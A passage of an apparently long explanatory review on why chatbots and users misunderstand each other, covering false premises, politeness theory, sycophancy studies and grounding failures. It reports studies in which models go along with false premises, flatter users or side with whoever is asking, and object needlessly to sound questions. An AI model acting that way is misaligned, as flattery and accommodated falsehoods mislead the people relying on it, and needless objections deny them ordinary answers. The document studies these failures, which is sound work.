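| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% → 88% | 4% → 32% |
| GPT-4o as a group of doctors | 2% → 81% | 10% → 65% |

According to the study's abstract, the models corrected 80 percent of false premises but also found false premises in 41 percent of sound questions. No single system in the detailed results has both figures, but all three show the same trade-off. The optimised prompts also lowered the models' scores on other medical tests, mostly by 5 to 15 percent.

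The sound questions were unusually tricky because models had written them to contain a false premise, but the specialists decided they didn't. Ordinary questions would probably cause fewer false alarms.

Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in everyday questions. They compared several methods on four sets of questions, using mostly small models along with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The methods that caught more false premises generally objected to more true ones. The researchers also gave the models premises on their own and asked whether they were true. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96 percent of the false premises about cancer but accepted only 31 percent of the true ones. It did better with simple facts from a database, rejecting 94 percent of the false premises and accepting 76 percent of the true ones. The trade-off arose because the models tended to reject whatever they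 couldn't confirm. A test made up entirely of false premises would therefore overstate how well they tell false premises from true ones.

Most real questions are sound, so a small rise in needless objections can outweigh a large rise in useful ones. Wang and colleagues used their estimate of 13 percent to calculate an overall score:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on sound questions

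By this measure, simply answering the question was the best method. A method that loses one point on sound questions has to gain about 6.7 points on questions with false premises to break even.

The same estimate shows what the new prompt would do to Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. For 1,000 questions, if the model behaved as it did on the two cancer sets, the results would be:

| | Usual prompt | New prompt |
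|---|---|---|
| False premises corrected | 53 | 114 |
| False premises missed | 77 | 16 |
| Sound questions wrongly corrected | 35 | 278 |
| Sound questions answered normally | 835 | 592 |

With the usual prompt, 77 of the 912 answers without a correction rest on a false premise. That is about 8 percent, compared with 13 percent for all questions, so a user learns only a little from the lack of a correction. The new prompt reduces the figure to under 3 percent, but it also raises the share of corrections that are mistaken from about 40 percent to 71 percent. Users who kept receiving needless corrections might start to ignore the good ones.

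The new prompt avoids 61 missed false premises but adds 243 needless corrections, so it is worth using only if a missed premise does at least four times as much harm as a needless correction. A missed premise surely does that much harm to a patient about to give up on treatable lymphoma. The prompt is also more useful where false premises are more common, as Wang and colleagues expect them to be in medicine and law. If more than about 37 percent of questions had a false premise, the prompt would be worth using even if both errors were equally harmful.

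A model that answers every question can also look almost perfect if a developer tests it only with sound questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model needlessly refused only 0.7 percent of 150 sound questions. But it made up answers to 69 percent of 110 other questions that took something false for granted, such as the existence of something that doesn't exist. Comparable small models did so 43 to 62 percentage points less often.

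### Why do models go along with false premises?

Models seem to accept some false premises because they don't know better. GPT-4o nearly always accepted false premises that it seemed to believe, and models given premises about cancer could hardly tell true from false. Wording also matters a lot, even when a model's knowledge stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 84 percent of false claims when the user asked neutrally, but 59 percent of the same claims when the user demanded a report. When asked neutrally, it also agreed with 80 percent of true claims, so it wasn't just objecting to everything. That figure rose to 91 percent when the user demanded a report, so the stronger wording made it more likely to agree whether or not a claim was true.

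A second explanation is that training on people's ratings makes models agreeable, because raters may prefer answers that go along with them. *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* found that models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests even though they had the information to do so. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat agreement as the outcome the user wants. This explanation fits the effect of wording well. However, these experiments compare requests and finished models without varying the training, so they can't show that ratings caused the agreement.

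Models might also leave false premises unchallenged because they learn from what people write, and people often do the same, partly to avoid embarrassing each other. GPT-4o answered 90 percent of the direct political questions correctly when the right answer was "yes" and 64 percent when it was "no". Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this gap to people's reluctance to disagree.

But people usually accommodate a premise because they trust the speaker on the point, as Bob trusted Alice about her sister. A user who calls it widely accepted that the Sphinx lies east of the Nile has no such authority. If models have copied this habit from people, they seem to apply it even when they have no reason to trust the user on the point. The experiments with the Sphinx and the German parties had no human comparison group, so they don't show how often people would let the same premises pass. *MedRedFlag*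 doesn't show this either, because the researchers selected only exchanges in which the clinician corrected the patient.

One result counts against all three explanations in their simplest form. Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of each patient's false assumptions, taken from the clinician's reply. GPT-5 then addressed at least one false assumption in all 100 responses, but 60 of those responses still accommodated one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the counts were 99 and 33. The models had the information they needed and were willing to disagree, since they had just told patients they were wrong. The researchers suggest that training has taught models that being helpful means answering the question asked, although a clinician can help by declining to answer it.

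That account fits the half-corrections better than a tendency to please the user does, and it suggests a different remedy. GPT-5 would need to learn to stop after warning that the question's premise is false, whereas a model that lacks knowledge needs better sources and one that avoids disagreement needs practice in disagreeing.

### When the answer carries the false premise

A user can also accept a false premise that comes from the model. Suppose Ruth's chatbot had written, "Stir in the nut-free paste last." The sentence is about when to add the paste, and it takes for granted that the paste contains no nuts. If Ruth questioned anything, it would probably be the timing. But the chatbot, unlike Alice talking about her sister, may have no information about the jar.

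Users may well miss such premises. Sieker and colleagues, discussing political discourse, point out that presuppositions make it easy to introduce misinformation indirectly. Search engines that write answers from retrieved sources carry a related risk. *Position* (2025) argues that these answers often mislead patients even when each fact is accurate, because the answer as a whole conveys something that the source didn't. That argument covers misleading impressions in general, and false presuppositions are only one way to create them.

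Researchers have measured very little of this. The experiments on false premises described above all start with the user's mistake and score the model's reply. They don't measure how often models introduce false premises, or how often users accept them. Even for users' own false premises, Lachenmaier and colleagues leave the effect of the model's answers on people's beliefs to future work. An experiment could give some readers a recipe that says "This paste is nut-free. Stir it in last", give others the version with "the nut-free paste", and record how many in each group check the label.

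A model's questions can contain false premises too. If the chatbot had asked Ruth whether she wanted the nut-free paste mild or hot, she might have answered "Mild". In the transcript, her answer would look like confirmation that the paste contained no nuts.

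## How does politeness mislead users and models?

People soften instructions by habit, which is why Ruth wrote "It'd be lovely if it could be nut-free" instead of "No nuts." Models also produce softened replies. When a chatbot calls an essay "a promising start", the writer has to decide whether that is praise or a gentle way of saying the essay needs rewriting.

### How politeness hides an instruction

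The best-known theory of this habit comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's book *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). They divide face, the public self-image that politeness protects, into two wants. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Criticism threatens positive face. A request threatens negative face, since it asks the listener to give up time or effort. Brown and Levinson call such acts face-threatening, and they expect people to soften an act more when it carries more weight. Abbaschian gives their formula for the weight as:

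W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the difference in power between them, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. Brown and Levinson offered the sum as an approximation.

Suppose each term runs from 0 to 5. If Ruth asks her sister to leave out the nuts, D and P are 0 and R is perhaps 1, so "No nuts, please" is enough. If she asks a volunteer cook she has never met, who also chairs the choir, D might be 4, P 3 and R 2. The total is 9, so she will probably apologise for asking. A chatbot has no power over her and loses no free time by helping, so the theory gives her little reason to be polite to it, but she writes to it as she would to a person. The formula also leaves out the consequences of the listener getting it wrong. The singers' allergies make the instruction much more important without making it more of an imposition,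 so Ruth may be as tactful about a dangerous ingredient as about a garnish she dislikes.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, list the theory's four broad strategies. Ruth's instruction could take any of these forms:

| Strategy | What Ruth might write | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on record (no softening) | "Take out everything that contains nuts." | Which ingredients contain nuts |
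| Positive politeness (building rapport) | "You've been brilliant with this. Shall we make it nut-free?" | Also that the suggestion is an instruction |
| Negative politeness (reducing the imposition) | "Sorry to be a nuisance, but could it possibly be nut-free?" | Also whether she would accept "no" |
| Off record (hinting) | "I never know what to do about nuts at these suppers." | Also whether she wants anything changed |

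Her actual sentence is negative politeness, because it leaves the listener free to decline. Wording like this is hard to interpret partly because people with very different needs use it. Suppose that half of the people who ask for a nut-free recipe are cooking for someone with an allergy, and the other half just prefer to avoid nuts. Of those with an allergic guest, 50 percent write "it must be nut-free" and 20 percent write "it'd be lovely". Of those with only a preference, 5 percent write "must" and 60 percent write "lovely". By Bayes' rule, the chance that there is an allergic guest is 91 percent after "must" but only 25 percent after "lovely":

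P(allergy | "lovely") = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25

With these invented numbers, a model that takes "lovely" as a preference is usually right. It should still treat the wish as a rule, because removing every trace of nuts takes almost nothing away from a guest who only has a preference, and leaving some in could kill a guest with an allergy.

Some hints are clear. "Two of the singers are badly allergic to nuts" is also off record, because it makes no request, but it would have given the model more information than a blunt "No nuts".

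### When polite conventions differ

Critics object to the "universals" in Brown and Levinson's title, arguing that the theory generalises from some cultures to all. The formula allows for some variation, since R depends on the culture. But a listener who has the right value for R may still not know what a particular polite phrase means in that culture.

In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas described two kinds of pragmatic failure that can occur even when both people speak the language well. Pragmalinguistic failure occurs when people have different conventions for expressing an act. In one of Abbaschian's examples, the routine Chinese greeting "Have you eaten?" strikes an English speaker as intrusive. Sociopragmatic failure occurs when people differ over what is appropriate, such as whether an employee may accept coffee the first time the boss offers it.

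Iranians practice taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they don't expect others to accept and at first turn down things they may want. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested language models on taarof with 450 role-play scenes. In one, a taxi driver ends a ride by saying, "Be my guest this time." He expects the passenger to insist on paying, so a passenger who politely thanks him and leaves has taken him too literally.

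The test worked as follows:

1. Each scene described a place, two roles, some background and an opening remark, and the model wrote the reply. The standard version was in English and said that the scene took place in Iran.
2. The researchers took the expected behaviour from academic and cultural sources, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the scenes. Taarof was appropriate in 70 percent of them and out of place in the rest.
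3. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation. It agreed with human judgements on 94 percent of a sample of 50.
4. Thirty-three people, in three groups of eleven, answered 30 of the scenes for comparison.

| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60% | 87% |
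| Native speakers of Persian | 82% | 91% |

The models, which date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, did about as well as people from outside the culture. They did better when the scenes were in Persian. DeepSeek V3 went from 37 to 69 percent, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. So they had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it in English, even when told that the conversation was in Iran.

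In about 44 percent of cases the model had to begin the ritual itself, so it could fail without misunderstanding anything the other person had said. The taxi scene is closer to Ruth's problem, because the driver says something different from what he wants.

A polite reply can also hide the failure. A program that grades politeness rated 84 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42 percent of the replies did what Iranian etiquette required. These results support the critics' claim that distance, power and imposition aren't enough to show what a polite phrase means. They don't refute the idea of face, which could help explain why a driver offers a free ride and a passenger refuses it.

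### How a user's tone changes the answer

Users also express feelings and attitudes along with their questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether these affect a model's accuracy. They rewrote answers from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style and trained five models on them. They compared each warm model with its original version on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

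On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France, the gap was 11 points.

To check whether the extra training itself was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These did about as well as the original models or better.

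These experiments show that tone can affect accuracy, but they don't show that the models misunderstood the question. A sad user who asks whether the Earth is flat is asking the same question as a cheerful one. The warm model may have treated the sad user's message as a request for comfort, or it may have learned to agree more readily with anyone who seems upset.

Ibrahim and colleagues added expressions of feeling to questions but didn't soften instructions. A closer test of Ruth's problem would state the same requirement in all four of Brown and Levinson's forms and count how often the model's recipe still contained nuts. A command and a hint differ in more than politeness, so the test should also include blunt and polite versions that both mention the allergy.

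### How much kindness is there to discount?

When a friend says that a poem "wasn't terrible", the poet knows that friends avoid saying "bad" and takes the comment as less favorable than it sounds. People discount compliments, apologies and polite agreement in a similar way. To discount a model's polite remarks correctly, a user would need to know how often it makes them when they aren't deserved.

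In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a test called ELEPHANT to measure social sycophancy, which they define as preserving the user's face too much, either by affirming someone who is in the wrong or by avoiding a needed correction. They gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with people's answers.

| What the reply did | Models | People |
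|---|---|---|
| Reassured the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Used indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggested only ways of coping | 53% | 17% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

The people were Reddit users and professional advice columnists, who had no friendship with the user to protect, so the user's own friends might have been gentler.

The researchers also used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. Other users had blamed the writer in half of the posts. On average, the models cleared 42 percent of these writers. If the models also cleared everyone the forum considered innocent, about 30 percent of the people they cleared were at fault by the forum's standards, and the share is higher if they cleared fewer of the innocent.

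More recent models still do this, and Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found that the rate depends on how people reach them. They compared the consumer apps with the programming interfaces, or APIs, through which developers and most researchers use the models. These are the combined rates for reassurance, indirectness, accepted framing and siding with the user:

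| Model | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 82% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 47% |

Klem and Peters caution that some of what they counted may be appropriate empathy or politeness, but their test of moral judgement is harder to explain that way. They described 1,000 conflicts to each model twice, once from each side, and asked only for a verdict. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82 percent of the conflicts through the API and 43 percent in the app. A model that clears whoever is asking gives the user no information about who was right.

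All of these figures measure flattery and softness in the replies. A user who expects flattery could read every one of those replies correctly.

### Do users discount it?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had blamed them. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that had instructions either to treat their behaviour as justified or to treat it as unjustified. Compared with people who received criticism, those who received affirmation changed as follows:

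| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a human or AI label | +43% | −21% |
| Their own conflict, in a live chat | +25% | −10% |

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers report that people often interpreted neutral replies as implicit approval, which is evidence that they misread those replies.

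The experiment with labels was the most direct test of discounting. Its 801 participants were told that a reply came from either another person or an AI system, although the text was the same. They trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to how strongly the reply affected their judgement of the conflict. This doesn't establish how much they would have discounted a friend's approval, because the human in the experiment was a stranger.

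Participants often described the affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people who talked to the critical model made such comments about as often. In the live chats, the researchers had chosen the model's stance before the conversation began, so anyone who took that stance for an impartial verdict was mistaken, whether the model affirmed or criticized them. In the experiment with labels, affirmation also had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective.

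Some users start discounting a model's praise only after they notice a pattern of flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online posts about ChatGPT and found that some users lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Until then, they had apparently taken the praise as a genuine assessment. Others knew that ChatGPT was validating them and still found it helpful, so they hadn't misread it. People who never noticed any flattery would have had no reason to post about it.

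Asking for an honest opinion may make the problem worse. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that models gave substantially more excessive praise when users asked for an evaluation. Praise for users' ability was also excessive more often than praise for their achievements. Users therefore have more reason to doubt "You're a gifted writer" than "You finished the chapter."

An apology can suggest that the speaker will be more careful, as well as that they regret the mistake. If a cook apologises for overlooking the cashews, Ruth will expect him to check the next jar. A chatbot might apologise and then make the same mistake, and ChatGPT's apology to Amanda Guinzburg was itself misleading. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues concern approval and criticism, so they don't show how far users discount apologies.

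### Criticism that sounds like praise, and the reverse

Discounting can also go wrong when the model's intended message is critical. Zhao and Hawkins compared how people and models give feedback on a performance, such as a presentation, that they privately rate from zero to three hearts. Zhao and Hawkins told them to be informative, kind or both, or gave them no goal.

When choosing from a fixed list, the larger models behaved much as people do. When told to be both kind and informative about a terrible performance, they preferred "It wasn't terrible" to "It was bad". But when the only goal was to be informative, people often chose "It was bad", while models sometimes still chose softer wording. A performer who believed the softened version would think the performance had gone better than it had.

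In a second experiment, 156 people and three models wrote their own feedback. When the performance was good, people used fewer hedges and other forms of negative politeness, but the models kept using them. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that readers might therefore mistake a model's praise for veiled criticism. That is plausible, since a friend who liked a presentation would rarely write "I found it to be somewhat effective". Zhao and Hawkins didn't test what readers understood, but they asked another 156 people which feedback they preferred. Those people chose the model's feedback over the human's in 66 percent of comparisons.

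This result shows that readers prefer how the models write, but readers can prefer a comment they misunderstand. Asking them to guess the number of hearts from each comment would have shown whether they were adjusting correctly for how models word their feedback.

### Liking the reply without misreading it

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured users' approval and compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to be objective, one told to be mildly flattering, one told to be strongly flattering, and one with no added instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective version was right 82 percent of the time, the version with no added instructions 60 percent, and the strongly flattering version 9 percent.

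In separate studies, 200 people discussed political questions with one of the versions, and 198 got feedback from one on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate either flattering version significantly better than the unmodified one. They changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to, and their final emails were of similar quality. The results show what people like, but give no sign that the flattering versions misled them.

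People don't always prefer a warmer chatbot. In *CompanionSim* (2026), participants in the United States liked and trusted simulated chatbots that behaved like companions slightly less. They also reacted badly to chatbots that invalidated the user, so they didn't simply want bluntness.

### Why keep politeness at all?

Politeness makes it easier for people to ask for help and accept correction. Cheng, Yu and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to take polite advice than harsh or commanding advice. People can also lose face by admitting a misunderstanding, as Abbaschian notes. If a chatbot's reply made Ruth feel foolish for not mentioning the allergies, she might be less willing to correct it next time. When users stop asking for help or correcting the chatbot, they lose one of the few chances to discover a misreading.

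The experiments also suggest that a friendly tone does less harm than undeserved approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues presented the same verdicts in warm, human-like wording and in neutral, machine-like wording. The wording did not significantly affect whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. So a model could in principle stay friendly while telling users they are wrong.

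Developers may find it hard to make a model both accurate and polite. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to make only the style of their training examples warmer, but the resulting models also made more mistakes. Naveed and Fain told their objective version to remain respectful, but participants still found it less respectful than the other versions. People may take disagreement as disrespect even when a model phrases it politely.

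A reply can state a danger plainly and still be polite to the user. "You might perhaps want to have a quick look at the paste" is courteous, but Ruth could think checking is optional. "Happy to make it nut-free. Some korma pastes contain cashews, so don't use one until you've checked the label" is just as courteous and much harder to misread.

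## Why does neither side notice?

Ruth and the chatbot each had a chance to discover the misunderstanding about the nuts. The chatbot could have asked how strict she needed to be, and she could have questioned the jar of curry paste. People talking to each other have the same chances, and they overestimate how well they use them. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, asked 20 students and professors what would happen if someone suddenly began talking mid-conversation as if to somebody else. All 20 expected the other person to notice.

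### Crossed conversations

Galantucci and Roberts then created that situation. Two students in separate rooms typed messages to each other for 15 minutes to find the colour differences between their copies of a cartoon of five famous people. Meanwhile, another pair did the same with a cartoon of five other people. Four times, the software swapped partners between the pairs for 30 seconds each time without any sign of it, so a student might suddenly read about a celebrity who wasn't in their cartoon.

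Afterwards, the researchers told the students that half of the participants had received some messages meant for someone else, and offered them $3 for correctly saying which half they were in. But the software had crossed everyone's chat. Eight of 19 students (42 percent) said theirs had been normal. In a second study, pairs discussed which famous people they would like to spend a day with, and five of 15 students missed the crossings. Among the 11 students in that study whose transcripts clearly showed a crossing, three missed it (27 percent, the lowest figure).

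The misunderstanding was visible in most of the transcripts. Four people who hadn't taken part correctly identified 19 of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first study and 16 of the 20 from the second. But they knew what to look for and didn't have to keep a conversation going.

The percentages are very imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 20 to 67 percent for the 42 percent figure, and 6 to 61 percent for the 27 percent figure. Some of the answers were also guesses. When the researchers ran the chats with 20 new people and no crossings, six (30 percent) still said theirs had been crossed. The researchers had left out six participants whose other answers contradicted their guess, but this would not exclude people who guessed consistently.

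A rough correction for guessing uses everyone's answers. In the crossed chats, 26 of 40 people (65 percent) said "crossed". Let d be the share who really noticed, and suppose that the rest guessed "crossed" as often as people in the normal chats did:

0.65 = d + 0.30 × (1 − d), so d = 0.5

By this estimate, about half of the participants missed the crossings, which is more than the published figures suggest.

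Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, dealt with guessing by replacing one message from each partner with their own and later asking people to find it. In one study, the planted message wrongly named a celebrity, such as Oprah, as one of the six people in the picture. In the other, it gave the sender the wrong gender, although the partners had met face to face. Excluding the unreliable guessers, 26 of 68 people (38 percent, confidence interval 27 to 51 percent) hadn't noticed. More people missed the wrong celebrity (43 percent) than the wrong gender (33 percent), but that difference could be due to chance.

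The researchers then told everyone that one line was fake and showed them the transcript. Of the 26 people who had noticed nothing, 14 still couldn't pick a line within three lines of the fake one. Chatbot users can also scroll back and reread, but they may still not find what they missed.

These students had little reason to care about accuracy, since nothing depended on which celebrity they preferred. Micklos, Walker and Fay (2020), in *Are People Sensitive to Problems in Communication?*, gave 44 pairs a task that required accuracy. Over 72 rounds of text chat, one partner described an abstract shape and the other tried to pick it out. The person picking was less confident in rounds that failed. Pairs also failed more often in rounds where someone asked for clarification, presumably because people asked when a description was hard to follow. So people can sense trouble and tend to ask about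 it when it occurs. But they had a poor description to puzzle them, and Ruth had no such warning because the chatbot's recipe made sense to her.

### Feeling sure of having understood

Someone who feels certain has no reason to ask. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) describes an experiment with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers who sat back to back. One partner said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings by tone of voice. The speaker might be angry that the other person was late, for example, or suspect them of planning a surprise. The listener then chose from the four meanings, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Later, 120 Americans who knew no Chinese listened to recordings and made the same choice, with the phrases and meanings written in English.

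| Listeners | Correct | How often listeners thought they were correct | How often speakers thought listeners were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers | 44% | 85% | 70% |
| Americans with no Chinese | 35% | 65% | 50% |

The Americans did better than chance, so they learned something from tone of voice, but much less than they thought. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, with an average correlation between 0.09 and 0.23, depending on who was judging whom.

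In 61 percent of attempts between partners who shared a language, both believed they had succeeded, and in 48 percent of those they were wrong. So in about 29 percent of all attempts, the listener misunderstood and neither partner suspected it. Listeners misunderstood 56 percent of the phrases in total, so by a rough estimate, half of the misunderstandings went undetected.

The listeners couldn't reply, so the experiment resembles an email or a voicemail more than a conversation. The researchers expect feedback to help, but point out that it can be ambiguous too. In their example, a man named Y. Bassok was booking a ticket with a travel agent. When she asked for his first initial, he said "Y". She heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation, which revealed the misunderstanding, and he corrected it. Then he spelled out his surname. She took the final letters, O and K,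 to mean "OK", said "OK" in reply, and sent a ticket for Y. Bass.

### Explaining away what does not fit

Galantucci and Roberts suggest that the expectation of relevance, which lets people understand implicatures, can also hide mistakes. Suppose a student's partner suddenly praises a celebrity who isn't in the picture. The student might reason as follows:

1. The remark doesn't fit the picture.
2. The partner is presumably still cooperating, so the remark must be relevant somehow.
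3. Perhaps the partner is joking, or has mixed up two people.
4. Either explanation makes sense of the remark, so there is nothing to ask about.

This reasoning turns "I wore gloves" into an answer about fingerprints. It usually works, because jokes and slips are far more common than messages from a stranger in another room.

The crossed chats don't show that the students reasoned this way. They may have been skimming, or cared more about keeping the chat pleasant than getting the content right. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) recounts more direct evidence from experiments by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. He had people ask someone they believed was a therapist yes-or-no questions about their personal lives, and comment on each answer before asking the next question. The answers were random, but people treated them as considered advice and often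 explained what the therapist had meant.

People can also explain away oddities to preserve their idea of whom they are talking to. The psychologist Stanley Milgram told children aged 11 and 12 what to say while teachers interviewed them. Corti's *Developing the cyranoid method* reports that none of the teachers seemed to suspect that the children weren't speaking for themselves.

### Knowing that the partner is a machine

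*Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016) adapted Milgram's method to test whether people put less effort into fixing misunderstandings with a machine. All participants talked to Cleverbot, an early chatbot. Some read its replies on a screen. Others sat opposite a person who heard the replies through an earpiece and spoke them aloud, an arrangement called an echoborg. In each group, the researchers told only some participants that a program was producing the words.

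People were less likely to start a repair when they knew the words came from a program, and also when they read the words on a screen. (LSE's news article *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot* reports that the human body made no difference, but the paper found an effect of both.) Someone using a chatbot today is usually in both situations.

The number of repairs doesn't show why people made fewer of them. They might have noticed just as many misunderstandings but thought a program wasn't worth correcting, or they might have paid less attention. *A truly human interface* (2015) describes a related experiment in which nobody told the participants that a chatbot was involved. The vast majority of those who met an echoborg didn't sense anything robotic about the conversation, unlike those who used a text screen. So a human speaker led people to accept replies that might otherwise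 have revealed the chatbot.

Cleverbot also made far more obvious mistakes than current models do. People may have found it hopeless and given up on it, and they may be more willing to correct a model that they expect to respond well. The experiment is therefore a reason to expect fewer repairs with machines, but it can't be used to estimate how large the difference is today.

### How often models check

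If users often fail to notice a misunderstanding, the model could still prevent one by asking questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared how often people and models used grounding acts, which in this study meant clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: English lessons, emotional support and appeals for charity. Wherever the teacher, supporter or fundraiser spoke, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message instead, so that they could compare the two at the same point in the conversation.

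GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In one lesson, a student compared leading the class to being a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated the student without checking what the role was. In the emotional support conversations, people asked clarifying questions in 3 percent of their messages and GPT-3.5 in none.

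Shaikh and colleagues also varied how much they trained a small open model on preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones. With more of this training, the model's grounding acts matched people's less closely. In the data, 14 percent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18 percent of the rejected ones. Training on preferences can therefore make a model less likely to ask questions, at least when the data favors immediate answers.

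*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of real conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, both of which used OpenAI's models. The models clarified something in 2 percent of their messages, and users did so in 6 percent. In another set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2 percent of messages. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that the models asked often enough, but a rate of 2 percent isn't unusual for an assistant.

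The difference was larger for corrections and reworded requests, which made up about 23 percent of users' messages to models and 7 percent of messages to the human assistants. So users notice many problems, but the logs can't show how many they miss.

The models also used acknowledgements such as "I understand" too freely, which, according to Shaikh and colleagues, creates a false sense of understanding. *Is That Clear?* (2026) makes the related point that grounding acts affect how users judge a system as well as what information the system gets. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 percent of their messages, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. Extra material can make a clarifying question less necessary by covering several readings of a request, but it also gives the user more text in which to overlook a mistake.

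The researchers turned some of the logs into a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening requests. Some came from conversations in which the user went on to correct the model, clear something up or ask for more. A model had to respond to those with a suitable question and answer the rest. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 percent, while choosing at random would score 33 percent. They were right on 96 percent of the requests that needed no question and 2 percent of those that did.

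This is good evidence of how rarely those models asked clarifying questions, but weaker evidence of how often they should have. "What causes tailbone pain?" is counted as needing one, though a list of common causes would be a reasonable start. The users who supplied the requests were also reacting to older models. Some newer products, such as Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, ask questions before they begin.

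### When mistakes are out of sight

Mistakes that people can see prompt them to make corrections. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens between a person and a model when that evidence is missing. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 on a puzzle:

1. One partner, the Helper, saw a pattern made of four pieces. The other, the Worker, had 24 pieces, many of them similar, and had to recreate the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions.
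2. Half of the people were Helpers and half were Workers. GPT-4.1 took the other role.
3. In half of the pairs, the Helper received pictures of the Worker's progress. In the other half, the partners had only each other's messages.
4. Each pair did a practice puzzle and four more that used the same pieces in different arrangements. A puzzle ended when both partners agreed that they had solved it.

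Earlier research had found that pairs of people talk more and check more when they can't see the work. Poelitz and colleagues expected the same of human Helpers and AI Workers, but pairs without pictures used about as many words as pairs with pictures. Those without pictures also made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs. They mostly accepted what their partner had written and moved on, and they solved fewer puzzles.

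The pairs without pictures made more mistakes but fewer corrections. Anyone who judged understanding by the number of corrections in the transcripts would have concluded that these pairs understood each other better.

Some people did try to check. One Worker without pictures placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction instead of asking the Worker to describe the board. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people asked less over time because the model did so little with their questions. If so, some of them may have stopped asking even though they still had doubts, rather than because they noticed no problem.

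The study had only ten people for each combination of role and view, and it compared its results with earlier studies of people instead of running human pairs on the same puzzle. Another model, GPT-5.2, sorted the messages into clarifications, repairs and other categories. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues found in *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* that models agreed only weakly with people on such labels, particularly on when someone was signalling trouble. The difference in how many puzzles were solved doesn't depend on those labels, because the study's researchers compared each final pattern with the target.

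### Errors that users do catch

Conversation analysts study transcripts turn by turn to see how people show what they have understood. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) used this approach on exchanges with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They told ChatGPT that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke". ChatGPT assumed that the violin had broken and offered sympathy. When they mentioned being left with small pieces of glass, it gave advice about broken glass without saying that it had misread the first message.

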